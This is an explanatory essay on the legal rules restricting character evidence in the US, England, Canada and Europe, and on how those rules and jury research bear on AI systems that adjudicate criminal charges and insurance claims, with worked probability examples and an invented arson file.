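# Keeping moral character out of factual and legal judgments by AI adjudicators

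## Why courts restrict evidence of character

Character evidence is evidence about what kind of person someone is, offered to show how that person acted on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor might tell a jury that the defendant has stolen before, hoping they will conclude that he stole this time. Courts in the common-law tradition, which grew out of English law, generally don't allow this. The judges who developed the rule mostly conceded that character has some bearing on guilt, but they distrusted what listeners would do with the evidence.

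Those judges had human listeners in mind. An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a case or claim, or that drafts or recommends a decision for a person to sign. It usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training enables the model to answer questions and write documents about a case file. If the file mentions an old conviction, or a former landlord's opinion that the tenant is a liar, the model processes those words along with everything else.

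The fact-finder is whoever decides what happened, such as a jury, judge, arbitrator, claims handler or AI adjudicator. Deciding a case can also involve questions of law and penalty. Suppose a warehouse reports missing stock and the police charge one of its drivers. Whether the driver took the stock is a question of fact. Whether taking it with the intention of bringing it back counts as theft is a question of law, and the answer doesn't depend on the driver's character. What sentence should follow is a question of penalty. An insurance claim for a flooded kitchen divides the same way, into what caused the flood, whether the policy covers that kind of flood, and how much the insurer owes. The division matters because the law may exclude information from one of these questions but allow it in another. For example, a criminal record can be relevant to the sentence even when it can't be used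 to decide guilt.

Courts often have one person decide whether evidence is admissible and others decide how much weight to give it. Under the scheme in the Law Commission's *Evidence of Bad Character in Criminal Proceedings* (Report 273, 2001), which covers England and Wales, a Crown Court judge rules on whether the jury may hear about a defendant's past, and the jury then weighs whatever the judge admits. In the magistrates' courts, the magistrates do both jobs. They may have to learn of a conviction in order to rule that they should ignore it, and an AI adjudicator with the complete file is in the same position.

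### The American rule and its reasons

In United States federal courts, Rule 404(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence prohibits using evidence of a person's character or character trait to prove that the person "acted in accordance with the character or trait" on a particular occasion. The exceptions are mainly for criminal defendants who choose to raise the subject themselves. A 2006 amendment clarified that these exceptions do not apply in civil cases.

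The advisory committee that drafted Rule 404 acknowledged that its pattern of bans and exceptions rests "more in history and experience than in logic". The committee gave its fullest reason for restricting character evidence when it answered reformers who wanted to admit more of it in civil cases. It quoted the California Law Revision Commission, which thought such evidence slight in value, potentially very prejudicial, and likely to distract the fact-finder from what actually happened. The commission's strongest objection was that character evidence lets a fact-finder "reward the good man" and punish the bad one, whatever the evidence in the case shows. The same reason applies to an insurer's claims desk, even though Rule 404 does not bind it, because a policyholder whose kitchen flooded is owed the same money whether or not the claims handler likes her.

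The U.S. Supreme Court's *Michelson v. United States* (1948) is the best-known judicial statement of the worry. Michelson admitted paying a federal revenue agent but said the agent had demanded the money, so the verdict depended on which of them the jury believed. Michelson called five witnesses to his good reputation. The prosecutor asked four of them whether they had heard of his arrest 27 years earlier for receiving stolen goods. None had. The trial judge told the jurors that the question served only to test how well the witnesses knew Michelson's reputation, and that they should not hold the arrest against him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a defendant who offers evidence of his good reputation lets the prosecution explore the whole subject.

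Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, explained why the prosecution normally cannot raise a defendant's character. He accepted that character is relevant and that a defendant's record might logically be persuasive. But "it is said to weigh too much with the jury", who may prejudge a person with a bad record and deny him a fair chance to answer the particular charge. Jackson based this on "practical experience" rather than measurements, and he noted that earlier English law and some civil-law countries had no such ban. The rule therefore rests on a prediction about fact-finders, made by people who had watched many of them. The prediction could be wrong about some fact-finders, and it has not yet been shown to apply to software.

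### How the propensity inference runs

Rule 404(a) forbids the propensity inference, which goes from "this person has such a character" to "so this person probably did it this time". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), Justice Souter described this reasoning as inferring a bad character from an earlier bad act, and then taking that character as raising the odds of the later act. In the warehouse driver's case, the inference has four steps.

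1. The driver stole from an employer some years ago.
2. Someone who did that has a dishonest character.
3. A dishonest character lasts, and it shows itself in situations like this one.
4. So this driver is likelier to have taken the stock than another driver with the same access and no record.

Each link can fail. The earlier act may be a rumour or an unproved accusation; Michelson's jury had heard no proof that he was ever arrested. One theft may reflect a bad month more than a settled trait. On the third link, the Law Commission read the psychological research as giving little support to the idea that a person who is dishonest in one situation will generally be dishonest in another. The inference is stronger when the two situations are more alike. The Commission also warned that fact-finders can easily overestimate what a single earlier instance proves, and that a bare list of convictions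 rarely contains enough detail to judge this. The fourth link is a comparison, so it depends on how many of the other people who could have done it also have records, and that information is almost never in the file.

The inference can still be useful. If the driver had twice before taken stock from a loading bay by the same trick, most people would rightly want to know. The Law Commission therefore proposed admitting evidence of a defendant's past, rather than banning it outright, where it had substantial value on a disputed point and the interests of justice required it, after weighing the risk of prejudice. According to *A Practical Guide to Bad Character Evidence for Criminal Practitioners* (Rao, 2025), the Commission's work contributed to the Criminal Justice Act 2003, and Parliament acted on the view that people who determine facts need help to stay objective. The English approach regulates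 the inference, whereas the American rule forbids it with exceptions.

### Reasoning prejudice and moral prejudice

The Law Commission used two terms from the legal scholar A. Palmer to distinguish two errors that are both called "prejudice". Reasoning prejudice is giving character evidence more weight than its probative value warrants, meaning more than it should change the probability of a disputed fact. Moral prejudice is accepting weaker proof against a person because the person seems bad. A juror showing reasoning prejudice sincerely but too strongly believes that the defendant is guilty, whereas a juror showing moral prejudice may judge the doubt accurately and convict anyway.

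*Old Chief* shows why courts fear both. Johnny Lynn Old Chief was charged with possessing a gun after a serious criminal conviction, and with assault in the same incident. He offered to admit that he had a qualifying conviction so that the jury would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, and the jury learned that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the admission, which proved the point just as well with less danger. Souter quoted an earlier opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on the risk that an uncertain jury will convict "because a bad person deserves punishment". He added that jurors might also convict to get a dangerous man off the street, even if he was innocent this time.

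Bavli argues in the UC Davis Law Review that the usual account of character evidence understates its harm because it overlooks the beliefs and prejudices jurors already hold. Two jurors told of the same conviction may imagine different people. This matters for a system built on a language model, which has learned its associations from what people have written about thieves, addicts and liars.

### A worked example

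The two errors are easier to keep apart with numbers. *Modeling Relevance* (Lempert, 1977) supplied the tools, which were meant to help people think about the rules of evidence and expressly not as calculations for jurors. The main tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the disputed fact were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the culprit left type A blood, and the defendant has type A blood, as does half the pool of suspects. The match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a one-in-two chance if he is innocent, so the ratio is 2. Even odds of guilt become two to one, or a probability of 67%.

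In the driver's case, using invented figures, the other evidence puts guilt at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the old theft conviction has a true likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A fact-finder who treats the ratio as 4 gets odds of 6 to 1, or 86%, and the difference between the two percentages is reasoning prejudice.

Moral prejudice can lower the amount of proof a fact-finder demands. In Lempert's model, if convicting an innocent person is *r* times as regrettable as acquitting a guilty one, a fact-finder who wants to minimize expected regret should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds *r*/(*r* + 1). The law sets no percentage for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose it is 90%, which corresponds to *r* = 9. If jurors think the defendant is evil, a mistaken conviction may seem only three times as bad as a mistaken acquittal. The threshold then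 falls to 75%, even though the facts of the crime haven't changed.

| Weight given to the old conviction | Probability of guilt | Verdict if the bar is 90% | Verdict if the bar is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio, 1.5 | 69% | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Inflated ratio, 4 | 86% | Not guilty | Guilty |

Neither giving the prior conviction too much weight nor lowering the standard of proof changes the verdict here on its own. The fact-finder convicts the driver only if it makes both errors. Someone who checked it only for changed verdicts could therefore record either error alone as harmless.

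That result depends on the figures, especially the high standard of proof in a criminal trial. Most civil disputes require only a probability above 50%. Suppose an insurer's other evidence supports a 30% chance that a claim is fraudulent, and the claimant has an old conviction with the same true ratio of 1.5. Weighing the conviction correctly raises the chance of fraud to 39%, so the insurer should pay. If the adjudicator instead uses a ratio of 4, the chance rises to 63% and the claimant loses, even though the standard of proof has not been lowered.

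If an AI adjudicator finds against people with criminal records at a 75% probability of guilt and against everyone else only at 90%, it has the fault that the law calls moral prejudice, whether or not anything inside it resembles distaste. Evidence can also do harm when it has no bearing on guilt. Lempert imagines a defendant who backs the liberal candidate in a conservative town where only one voter in ten does. If liberals are no more likely than their neighbours to commit the crime, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the probability of guilt should not change, but a jury of angry conservatives may still require less proof to convict.

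The example is weakest in assuming a "true" ratio of 1.5. Scholars have tried to estimate such ratios by comparing how common a record is among the guilty and in the general population. Robinson criticises that method in *Incorporating implicit knowledge into the Bayesian model of prior conviction evidence*. Lempert shows how much a bad guess can distort the ratio. If one assailant in 500 is a heroin addict and one in 1,000 other people is, addiction has a ratio of 2, but a juror who thinks only one in 10,000 other people is an addict will treat it as 20. He adds that tenfold errors matter most when the true ratio is small. Mistaking 100 for 1,000 seldom changes the outcome, because either figure is usually decisive. Lempert thinks the evidence that rules like 404 exclude is rarely very probative on the point for which they exclude it, so it is the kind of evidence that does the most harm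 when jurors give it too much weight.

### The case for telling the fact-finder everything

Many lawyers would rather let juries hear a defendant's criminal record. When the Law Commission consulted on a proposal to read out every defendant's convictions at the start of the trial, it drew more support than any option except the one the Commission preferred. Supporters said that the rule would be simple, that records are often relevant, and that jurors guess at them anyway. Many added that society should trust the jury, and several found the contrary view patronising. Lord Justice Phillips replied to this last complaint that perhaps judges assume jurors will give a record too much weight because they feel they would risk doing so themselves.

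The Law Commission rejected the proposal. It thought fact-finders could more easily set aside a vague suspicion that the defendant has some record than the knowledge that he has three convictions for burglary and one for indecent assault. It also questioned whether there was any foundation for trusting fact-finders with such evidence, and held that without convincing evidence that prejudice would not affect them, the rules should err on the side of caution. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to admit the evidence. A buyer of an AI adjudicator can do the same by requiring the vendor to show that character information does not distort the system's findings before the system is given any.

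Some of the Commission's other reasons apply less well to AI adjudicators. It feared that trials would take longer because defendants would spend court time explaining old misconduct in a case about something else. Software can read a long file in seconds, so delay matters little, although the person being judged still has to answer for the past. The argument about accumulation applies very well. The Law Commission observed that police are more likely to question someone with a record about the next crime, and that a court that hears of the record is more likely to convict. The conviction then adds to the record, which leaves the person in a worse position the next time. An insurer creates the same loop when it lets an old fraud marker influence a doubtful claim and then files the refusal as a second marker.

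## Sorting permitted uses of character from forbidden ones

No one can test an AI adjudicator for contamination without first deciding what counts as contamination. That depends on the question being decided, since the law may bar the warehouse driver's old conviction from the question of guilt but allow it at sentencing. Whoever builds or buys the tool should therefore list each question it answers, along with the character information that could affect the answer, and mark each item as permitted or barred for that question.

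### How character information gets in

The list should cover more than formal evidence. In an ordinary claim or court file there are at least six routes.

- Police reports often list earlier arrests, and officers add remarks such as "known to us".
- Pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case, include whatever the opposing lawyer thought would do damage.
- A claims history shows past losses, refusals and fraud markers. Many insurers could attach it to every new claim without anyone choosing to.
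- Handlers' notes contain opinions ("evasive on the phone") that nobody meant as evidence.
- Photographs of a burnt kitchen may also show empty bottles or a tattoo, which matters if the model can read images.
- The model may have learned about a named party from news stories or court opinions in its training text. Deleting pages from the file does nothing about this.

In human trials, too, impressions of character reach jurors by informal routes. Goode's *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* describes the lawsuit of Hynes, a prisoner who said that guards had beaten him. The appeals court held that the jury should not have heard that the prison had disciplined him five times. But the jurors had also seen Hynes in a nice gray suit, and the guards' lawyer complained that he could have passed for an altar boy. Goode quotes the scholar Samuel Gross, who compared the character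 rules to a hunting law that bans rifles but not shotguns, traps or poison.

### What counts as character

Anderson (2012), in *Recognizing Character*, proposes that evidence is character evidence only if it suggests a tendency to behave in some way (propensity) and people approve or disapprove of that tendency (morality). Dishonesty and cruelty meet both conditions. Forgetfulness after a stroke meets only the first, because it helps predict what the person will do but nobody blames them for it.

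Habit also falls outside the ban. Rule 406 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party prove a person's habit to show what that person did on a particular occasion. The drafters' note, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), describes a habit as a regular response to a repeated, specific situation, such as taking a certain stairway two stairs at a time. An adjudicator deciding whether a woman left her heater on may therefore consider her habit of switching it off at the wall every night, but not her careful character.

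Judges don't apply these boundaries consistently. Goode found courts treating a pilot's four failed knowledge tests and a surgeon's usual technique as character evidence. In England and Wales, the official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* define misconduct as an offence or "other reprehensible behaviour", and say Parliament meant this to be broad. Two people making a list for the same tool will therefore disagree about some items. It is safer to include a doubtful item and record why it was marked as it was than to leave it out.

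### Uses that American law permits

Sometimes a party has to prove someone's character. Suppose a father lends his car to a son he knows is a dangerous driver, and the son injures someone. If that person sues the father for lending the car, the son's fitness to drive is part of the claim. Rule 405(b) allows specific incidents as proof, which the drafters considered both the most convincing kind of character evidence and the most likely to arouse prejudice.

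It is easy to apply this category too broadly. In *Crumpton v. Confederation Life Insurance Co.* (1982), a daughter claimed on her father's accidental-death policy. A neighbour had shot him, and the insurer said he had raped the neighbour days earlier and so should have expected to be hurt. The appeals court allowed witnesses to testify to the father's good character, partly on the theory that his character was an essential element of the case. Goode calls that theory "clearly wrong". The jury had to decide whether he committed the rape, and neither side needed to prove what kind of man he was.

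Rule 404(b) permits evidence of other acts for purposes that don't depend on character, such as proving motive, plan, knowledge, identity or lack of accident. Goode's example is *Knight v. Miami-Dade County*, in which police officers shot all three people in a car and said the driver had tried to run them over. The driver had a felony conviction and a probation hearing the next day. Both of his passengers were also on probation, and he might have lost his own probation for being caught with them. The conviction therefore gave him a reason to flee. The jurors could use it as evidence of that motive, but they could not reason that a felon is the sort of person who attacks the police.

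Courts often recite the permitted purposes without checking that the reasoning fits. In *Wilson v. City of Chicago* (1993), a man said that a police lieutenant had tortured him into confessing. The appeals court approved testimony from two other arrestees, one of whom said the lieutenant had used an electroshock device on him nine days earlier. The court called this evidence of intent, opportunity, preparation and plan. Goode argues that the jury was really meant to infer that the lieutenant beat this prisoner because he beat others. The problem extends to ordinary cases, since according to *Character Assassination* (Capra and Richter, 2018), courts use Rule 404(b) to admit other misdeeds in criminal trials every day.

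Since December 2020, federal prosecutors have had to give written notice of the permitted purpose and the reasoning that supports it. Anyone listing permitted items for an AI adjudicator can borrow this requirement by writing out the full inference next to each item. If the inference needs a step like "and he is that sort of person", the item belongs on the barred list unless another exception applies.

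Under a third exception, Rule 608 allows evidence about a witness's character for truthfulness, and Rule 609 allows certain convictions for the same purpose. Courts admit convictions for crimes of dishonesty almost automatically, but apply a stricter test to those more than ten years old. The effect of this evidence is hard to confine to the question of truthfulness. If the driver testifies that he never touched the stock, disbelieving him because of his old theft conviction comes very close to finding that he took it. Goode's proposal doesn't cover this use, but he notes that scholars have criticised it widely. Some agencies avoid the issue. In Ruling 16-3p, for example, the U.S. Social Security Administration tells staff that assessing a disability claimant's symptoms is not an examination of character.

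In criminal and civil sexual-offence cases, Rules 413 to 415 let the fact-finder consider other sexual assaults or child molestation by the accused person, and even draw the propensity inference from them. Federal Evidence Review notes that Congress passed these rules in 1994 without the usual rule-making process. According to Goode, it did so despite loud disapproval from the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Rule 412 protects the alleged victim by restricting evidence of that person's sexual history. A tool for these cases therefore needs separate lists of permitted and forbidden uses of character for the accused person and the alleged victim.

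Finally, a criminal record can usually count when a court fixes a penalty. Civil cases have no sentence, but lawyers sometimes use the question of damages to bring a record in. A woman named Smith sued two Baltimore police officers, saying they battered and unlawfully arrested her after they saw her filming them. The trial judge let the jury hear about her three prior arrests solely because they might affect her damages. The jury found for the officers on every count. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit could not see how the arrests were relevant to damages and ordered a new trial. An AI adjudicator that receives evidence about damages will also have it when deciding liability, unless someone separates the two questions.

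### Other legal systems draw the line elsewhere

A list written for American federal courts would be wrong in England. Section 101 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* gives seven grounds on which a criminal court may admit a defendant's bad character:

1. Everyone agrees to admit it.
2. The defendant brings it up.
3. It is important explanatory evidence.
4. It is relevant to an important issue between the defendant and the prosecution.
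5. It has substantial value on an important issue between the defendant and a co-defendant.
6. It corrects a false impression that the defendant gave.
7. The defendant attacked someone else's character.

The fourth ground is the widest because, under section 103 of the same Act, the issues include whether the defendant tends to commit offences of the kind charged, or tends to be untruthful. A previous conviction for the same kind of offence can establish the first tendency. English law therefore allows much of the reasoning that Rule 404 forbids. But if the defendant applies, the judge must exclude evidence offered under the fourth or seventh ground where admitting it would make the trial too unfair, and must consider in particular how long ago the earlier events took place.

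In *R. v. Handy* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada held that evidence of an accused person's earlier misconduct is presumptively inadmissible. To have it admitted, the prosecution must identify the exact issue it bears on and show that its value on that issue outweighs the prejudice. Judges consider how close in time and how similar the incidents were, how often they occurred, and whether anything distinctive connects them. Handy was accused of sexual assault, and his former wife was ready to describe seven earlier incidents of violence. She and the complainant had met before the alleged assault and talked about compensation money. The prosecution had not ruled out collusion, and the Court excluded the evidence. An AI adjudicator would need this kind of background to judge whether two similar accounts are independent.

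Much of continental Europe has no general ban on character evidence. Under free evaluation of proof, the judge weighs whatever is relevant and gives reasons that a higher court can review. This freedom has limits. Under German criminal procedure, for example, the court should establish a defendant's previous convictions only so far as they matter to the decision. Without a list of barred evidence, these systems rely more on written reasons to guard against misuse of character. That is awkward for AI adjudicators, because their stated reasons may differ from what caused the decision.

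Arbitrators and insurers are often not bound by evidence rules, but they still have to choose what may count. Leaving that choice to the model usually means letting everything count. They should write their own list of permitted uses before they see the model's results, because seeing the results first would tempt them to permit whatever produced the outcomes they liked.

### An arson file

In an invented case, a man's house burns down while he is out for the evening. He blames the wiring, but his insurer suspects he set the fire. The file contains a six-year-old fraud conviction, a handler's note that he is having an affair, and a claims history showing two other fires in the past ten years. The AI adjudicator must answer four questions. The table sorts the three items according to the American pattern, which the insurer has chosen to follow although it doesn't have to.

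| Item | Was the fire deliberate? | Was the policyholder responsible? | Is his account true? | What does the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud conviction | Only as motive | Only as motive | Permitted | Barred |
| Affair | Only as motive | Only as motive | Barred | Barred |
| Two earlier fires | Permitted, with conditions | Only if the method was distinctive | Only if he hid them | Barred |

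Inferring from the fraud conviction that the man would cheat his insurer is a propensity inference, so the conviction stays out of the first two questions unless it supplies a specific motive. Goode describes *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Gosdin* (1986), in which an insurer suspected that the owner of a burnt shopping center had set the fire. The jury could hear that he had just been released on bond on a burglary charge, because his need for money to defend himself was a possible motive. The insurer had also told the jury that he had faced charges of pimping, pandering and drug offences. The appeals court held that the jury should not have heard about these charges because they gave him no motive.

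If our policyholder still owes repayments from the fraud, the adjudicator needs to know about the debt, but a line reading "overdue court-ordered payments of $30,000" would be enough. The adjudicator can also consider the conviction when deciding whether his account is true, because Rule 609 would allow that if he testified in court. An insurer writing its own list might sensibly be stricter. A fifth question could be whether the conviction is itself part of the dispute. If the insurer says that he hid it when he applied for the policy, then it is, and using it requires no view of his character.

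The affair is the clearest item to bar. "He deceives his wife, so he would deceive us" meets both parts of Anderson's test. The note probably reached the file because a handler found it interesting. The affair would become relevant to motive if, say, messages showed that he wanted cash before a divorce. It could also matter if the woman is his alibi witness, since a close relationship may give her a reason to lie for him. The adjudicator can learn that the two are close without learning that he is married to someone else.

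### The two earlier fires and the doctrine of chances

The earlier fires are harder to classify. The doctrine of chances holds that the more often a rare kind of accident happens to the same person, the less believable it is as an accident. In the English case *Rex v. Smith* (1915), the prosecution charged a man with drowning his wife in the bath and proved that two of his other wives had died the same way. Supporters of the doctrine say this argument rests on the improbability of the coincidence and doesn't require a bad opinion of the defendant.

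Michigan's highest court accepted the argument in a case about fires. Justice Corrigan wrote the majority opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v Frederick James Mardlin* (2010), which restored Mardlin's conviction for burning his home. He had been connected with four other fires in the previous 12 years, involving homes and vehicles he owned or used, but none had been established as arson. Corrigan thought the lack of proof favoured admitting the earlier fires as evidence, since it gave jurors less reason to see Mardlin as a proven criminal. She held that fires offered to rebut a claim of accident need only belong to the same general category. Proving identity from a characteristic method requires much closer similarity, which is why the first two questions are treated differently in the table.

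Chief Justice Kelly dissented because the fires had so little in common. A truck had burned while Mardlin was ice fishing. An old van with mechanical problems had caught fire, and the fire chief found nothing suspicious. Another fire allegedly began when a roommate left a blanket on a heater. The majority's evidence of how often other people have fires was also thin. It noted that when the prosecutor asked the prospective jurors whether they had ever experienced a fire, one of them reported a single fire.

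The closest real case to the arson file is *Westfield Insurance Company v. Clarence R. Harris* (1998). Harris claimed for a house that burned in 1996, and his insurer wanted to tell the jury about seven earlier fire claims since 1979. The trial judge refused, and the jury awarded Harris $97,500. Judge Niemeyer, writing for the appeals court, ordered a new trial. Nobody had been home during almost all of the earlier house fires. Investigators had found signs of an accelerant in two earlier fires, and witnesses had twice seen Harris driving away minutes before someone discovered a fire. The court said that an accumulation of claims is at some point suspicious in itself, but it did not say at what point. Two earlier fires with no such details are much weaker evidence than Harris's seven.

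To judge whether repeated fires are suspicious, an adjudicator needs to know how often accidental fires strike similar homes. Suppose that a typical home has an accidental fire once every 300 years on average, and that each fire is independent of the others. The chance that a given household has three or more in ten years is then about six in a million, so an insurer with a million policyholders should expect about six such households by chance. If another six have three fires because someone set at least one of them, a household with that record is as likely to be innocent as not. Now suppose that the house has old wiring and a kerosene heater, and that homes like it burn once every 50 years. The chance rises to about 1,150 in a million, roughly 190 times higher. A model's finding that three fires are "too many to be a coincidence" therefore assumes a fire rate that is probably not in the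 file.

Goode calls the doctrine "bogus" and gives *Westfield* as an example of a court using it to avoid the character rule. There is a good argument for this criticism. If nothing connects the fires, the earlier ones are no more informative about this one than past coin tosses are about the next. The connection could be faulty wiring or a person who keeps choosing to burn things, and the second explanation looks a lot like propensity. The best reply is that the adjudicator can reach the second explanation from the number of fires alone, without first deciding that the policyholder is dishonest. That reply justifies only a narrow permission.

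Other courts have set conditions on evidence of earlier fires. In *McKean v. Nationwide* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania provisionally excluded four earlier fires unless the insurer could show that they were deliberately set, according to the law-firm blog Property Insurance Coverage Law. In *Bruce Hammann v. Hartford Accident and Indemnity Co* (1980), the trial judge admitted four fires that had led to insurance payments and excluded those that had not, and the appeals court approved. In the arson file, the insurer could reasonably be required to supply a fire rate for comparable homes, include what investigators found about each earlier fire, and use the earlier fires only to address whether the fire at issue was an accident.

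### Should an accurate AI be exempt?

Courts restrict character evidence because they expect people to misuse it, so the restrictions may seem unnecessary for an AI adjudicator that would use it correctly. Suppose testing showed that the adjudicator gave the driver's old conviction exactly its true likelihood ratio of 1.5 and applied the same 90% standard of proof to everyone. It would show neither reasoning prejudice nor moral prejudice. Withholding the conviction would leave its estimate at 60% when the evidence supported 69%, and the adjudicator would make more mistakes across many cases.

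Goode's article doesn't discuss AI, but its examples can support this argument. He wants to abolish the ban in civil cases because it keeps useful evidence from juries. In one of his examples, a hunter was alone in a room when part of his bow pierced his skull, and he died the next day. His family blamed the bow's design, and the manufacturer said he had put his head inside the bow. Based on the physical evidence, an expert thought the two explanations were equally likely. The trial court excluded six witnesses who would have said that the hunter was careful with bows. In another example, patients could not tell the jury that their surgeon had misplaced the same kind of screw in four other people that year. Most readers would want to know about the hunter's carefulness and the surgeon's other errors.

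Goode also argues that the ban distorts the weighing of evidence that has a permitted use. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Because of Rule 404, the judge can't count a propensity inference toward that value, even though the inference is logical, and must count the risk that jurors will draw it as a harm. He adds that civil cases involve fewer moral judgments and more varied evidence than criminal ones, which makes a blanket rule harder to defend. He thinks the standard of proof already accounts for the lower stakes of civil cases.

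But Goode would keep Rule 403, so a judge would still decide item by item what the jury hears, and he agrees that jurors may overvalue character. An AI adjudicator that reads the complete file has no judge to screen the evidence first. Abolishing the ban on character evidence for AI would therefore go further than Goode proposes, and it would have to rest entirely on the claim that the model is accurate.

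One reply is that accuracy isn't the only aim. A treatise that Goode quotes says that a person should be tried "for what he has done, and not for what he is". This principle is decisive against moral prejudice, because the driver's old theft cannot make him deserve punishment for a new one he didn't commit. It is less clearly an objection to accurate inference, because the tool would still be deciding whether he took the stock. A defender of the reply has to add that it is unfair to let someone's past make up for missing proof of a new offence, since he can't change his past. That argument seems right for a criminal charge, and for an insurer's finding of arson, which accuses the policyholder of a crime. It has much less force when the question is whether a surgeon misplaced a screw.

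Another reply concerns incentives. Commentators whom Goode cites fear that without the ban, police would pick the usual suspects and build cases on their character instead of looking for evidence, and that people with records might decide reform is pointless. To illustrate the second worry with invented numbers, suppose someone without a record has a 5% chance of punishment if innocent and 80% if guilty, so stealing adds 75 percentage points to the risk. If a record raises those figures to 30% and 90%, stealing adds only 60. In this example, even accurate use of records would weaken deterrence for people who have them, the group of most concern. Goode cites commentators rather than measurements for these effects, and it is unknown whether anyone responds to such differences.

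The concern about police can also apply to insurance, although Goode says it does not apply in civil cases because police and prosecutors don't start them. An insurer's fraud investigators choose which claims to examine, and a fraud marker is an obvious reason to choose one. If the marker is why the claim reached the adjudicator, counting it again at full weight exaggerates its value. The insurer may also have charged for the same history through a higher premium. Goode quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer on how pointless it is to tell an insurer that three past accidents shouldn't affect your rates. But refusing a claim requires a finding about one event, rather than the prediction about a group of customers used to set next year's price.

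Selective investigation also undermines the claim to accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 claimants with fraud markers and 1,000 without, and 40 in each group cheat. Investigators examine half of the marked claims and a tenth of the others, and they catch every cheat they examine. The records will show 20 frauds in the first group and 4 in the second. A model trained on those records would estimate that marked claimants cheat five times as often, when both groups cheat equally often. It would also score well on a test that used the same records as the correct answers. Criminal records have this flaw wherever police watch some people more closely than others.

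An insurer that wants the exemption could investigate a random sample of claims, chosen without regard to markers or history, and compare the tool's estimates with what investigators find. It would have to do this for each item and question, because a tool that gives the right weight to earlier fires may still give the wrong weight to a fraud conviction. A good result would answer the objection about accuracy, but the objection about fairness would remain for findings of arson or fraud, so the insurer should keep the propensity inference on the barred list for those findings.

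## How far character moves human fact-finders

Justice Jackson relied on experience when he wrote that a bad record weighs too much with juries. Researchers have since tested the idea, mostly by giving people the same case with different information about the defendant. Anyone buying an AI adjudicator needs these results for comparison, because the alternative is usually a person. If a tool's findings shift by five percentage points when the case file includes an old conviction, that shift could be smaller or larger than the shift in the findings of the claims handler it would replace.

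### A theft trial in five stages

In a 1992 study outside the courtroom, the psychologist Mark Alicke described a man who crashed while speeding home. Some readers were told he was rushing to hide a present for his parents, others that he was rushing to hide cocaine. Those told about the cocaine thought he had done more to cause the crash, although he drove the same way in both versions. Later experiments by Janice Nadler and others suggested that bad character raises ratings of blame, intention and causation even when it is unrelated to the act.

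Cheung and Lagnado (2023), in *Defendant character influences mock juror judgments of blame, guilt, and punishment*, pointed out that studies like Alicke's vary motive along with character. A man hiding cocaine has a worse motive as well as a worse character, and a bad motive can make a harmful act harder to excuse. They therefore varied the defendant's character but kept his motive the same. They analysed answers from 143 people in Britain, who read a shortened transcript based on a real theft case. The defendant had left a shop without paying. He said he had been in a rush, worried that he had left a tap running, and denied being dishonest.

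The participants read the case in five stages:

1. The prosecution opened its case, with nothing about character.
2. A security guard explained why he had noticed the man earlier. In the good version the man was helping an old lady with her bags, and in the bad version he was being rude to one who blocked his way. In the neutral version there just weren't many people in the shop.
3. The guard described the incident itself.
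4. The man testified. The good defendant had no convictions, and the bad one admitted to convictions for domestic violence and disorderly conduct.
5. The lawyers made their closing speeches, using the character information, and the judge told the jurors to consider it only in judging credibility.

After each stage, the participants gave a verdict and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the man was to be guilty, how much they blamed him, how intentional his actions were, how far he acted because he was a bad person, and how much they wanted to punish him.

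| Rating | After the guard's first remarks | At the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt | Lower for the good defendant | No significant difference |
| Blame | Lower for the good defendant | No significant difference |
| Intention | Lower for the good defendant | No significant difference |
| Acted because he is a bad person | Higher for the bad defendant than the good one | Still higher |
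| Desire to punish | Higher for the bad defendant than the good one | Still higher |

The early differences in guilt and blame came mainly from participants' leniency toward the helpful man. They were only slightly harsher toward the rude man. The study could separate these two effects because it included a neutral version for comparison.

Punishment followed a different pattern. Cheung and Lagnado report a significant gap between the good and bad defendants after the second, third and fifth stages, but not after the fourth, when the bad defendant admitted his convictions. The gap reappeared after the fifth because people became less keen to punish the good defendant. The lawyers' arguments about character may therefore have mattered more than the convictions themselves. The desire to punish also correlated more strongly with the belief that the man was a bad person (0.71) than with blame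 (0.54).

The judge had allowed the jurors to consider character only in judging credibility. Their credibility ratings did not differ between the versions, but character still affected punishment. Instructions of this kind don't always work.

Cheung and Lagnado say in their summary that character did not shift verdicts, but they concede that they could not determine whether it does. The case was so clear that only 22 of the 143 participants acquitted: ten who read about the good defendant, seven who read about the bad one and five who read the neutral version. Cheung and Lagnado also lean towards the view that character's influence on judgments of guilt fades once people have heard the evidence, but the clarity of the case may explain part of the fading. If nearly everyone becomes sure that a man is guilty, ratings of guilt bunch near the top of the scale whatever people think of his character.

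The experiment also relied on rudeness and disorderly conduct, which are weak evidence of theft. An earlier conviction for shoplifting might have had a longer-lasting effect. Cheung and Lagnado expect character to matter more in ambiguous cases, which they had deliberately avoided.

### Convictions and other accusations before juries

Evidence from real trials fits that expectation. Eisenberg and Hans (2009), in *Taking a Stand on Taking the Stand*, used data from more than 300 criminal trials in four large American counties. After allowing for the strength of the other evidence, they concluded that juries seemed to rely on a criminal record to convict when the rest of the case would not normally have been enough. In the warehouse driver's case, a record would therefore matter most when the other evidence leaves his guilt near the threshold. However, the records were not assigned at random,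 so some other difference between the trials could explain the result.

Eisenberg and Hans also found that juries rarely learned of a defendant's criminal record unless he testified. Of defendants with records, 45% testified, compared with 60% of those without. A record can therefore hurt a defendant even if the jury never hears about it, because he may stay silent to keep it out. An AI adjudicator with the complete file would see the record whether or not he testified.

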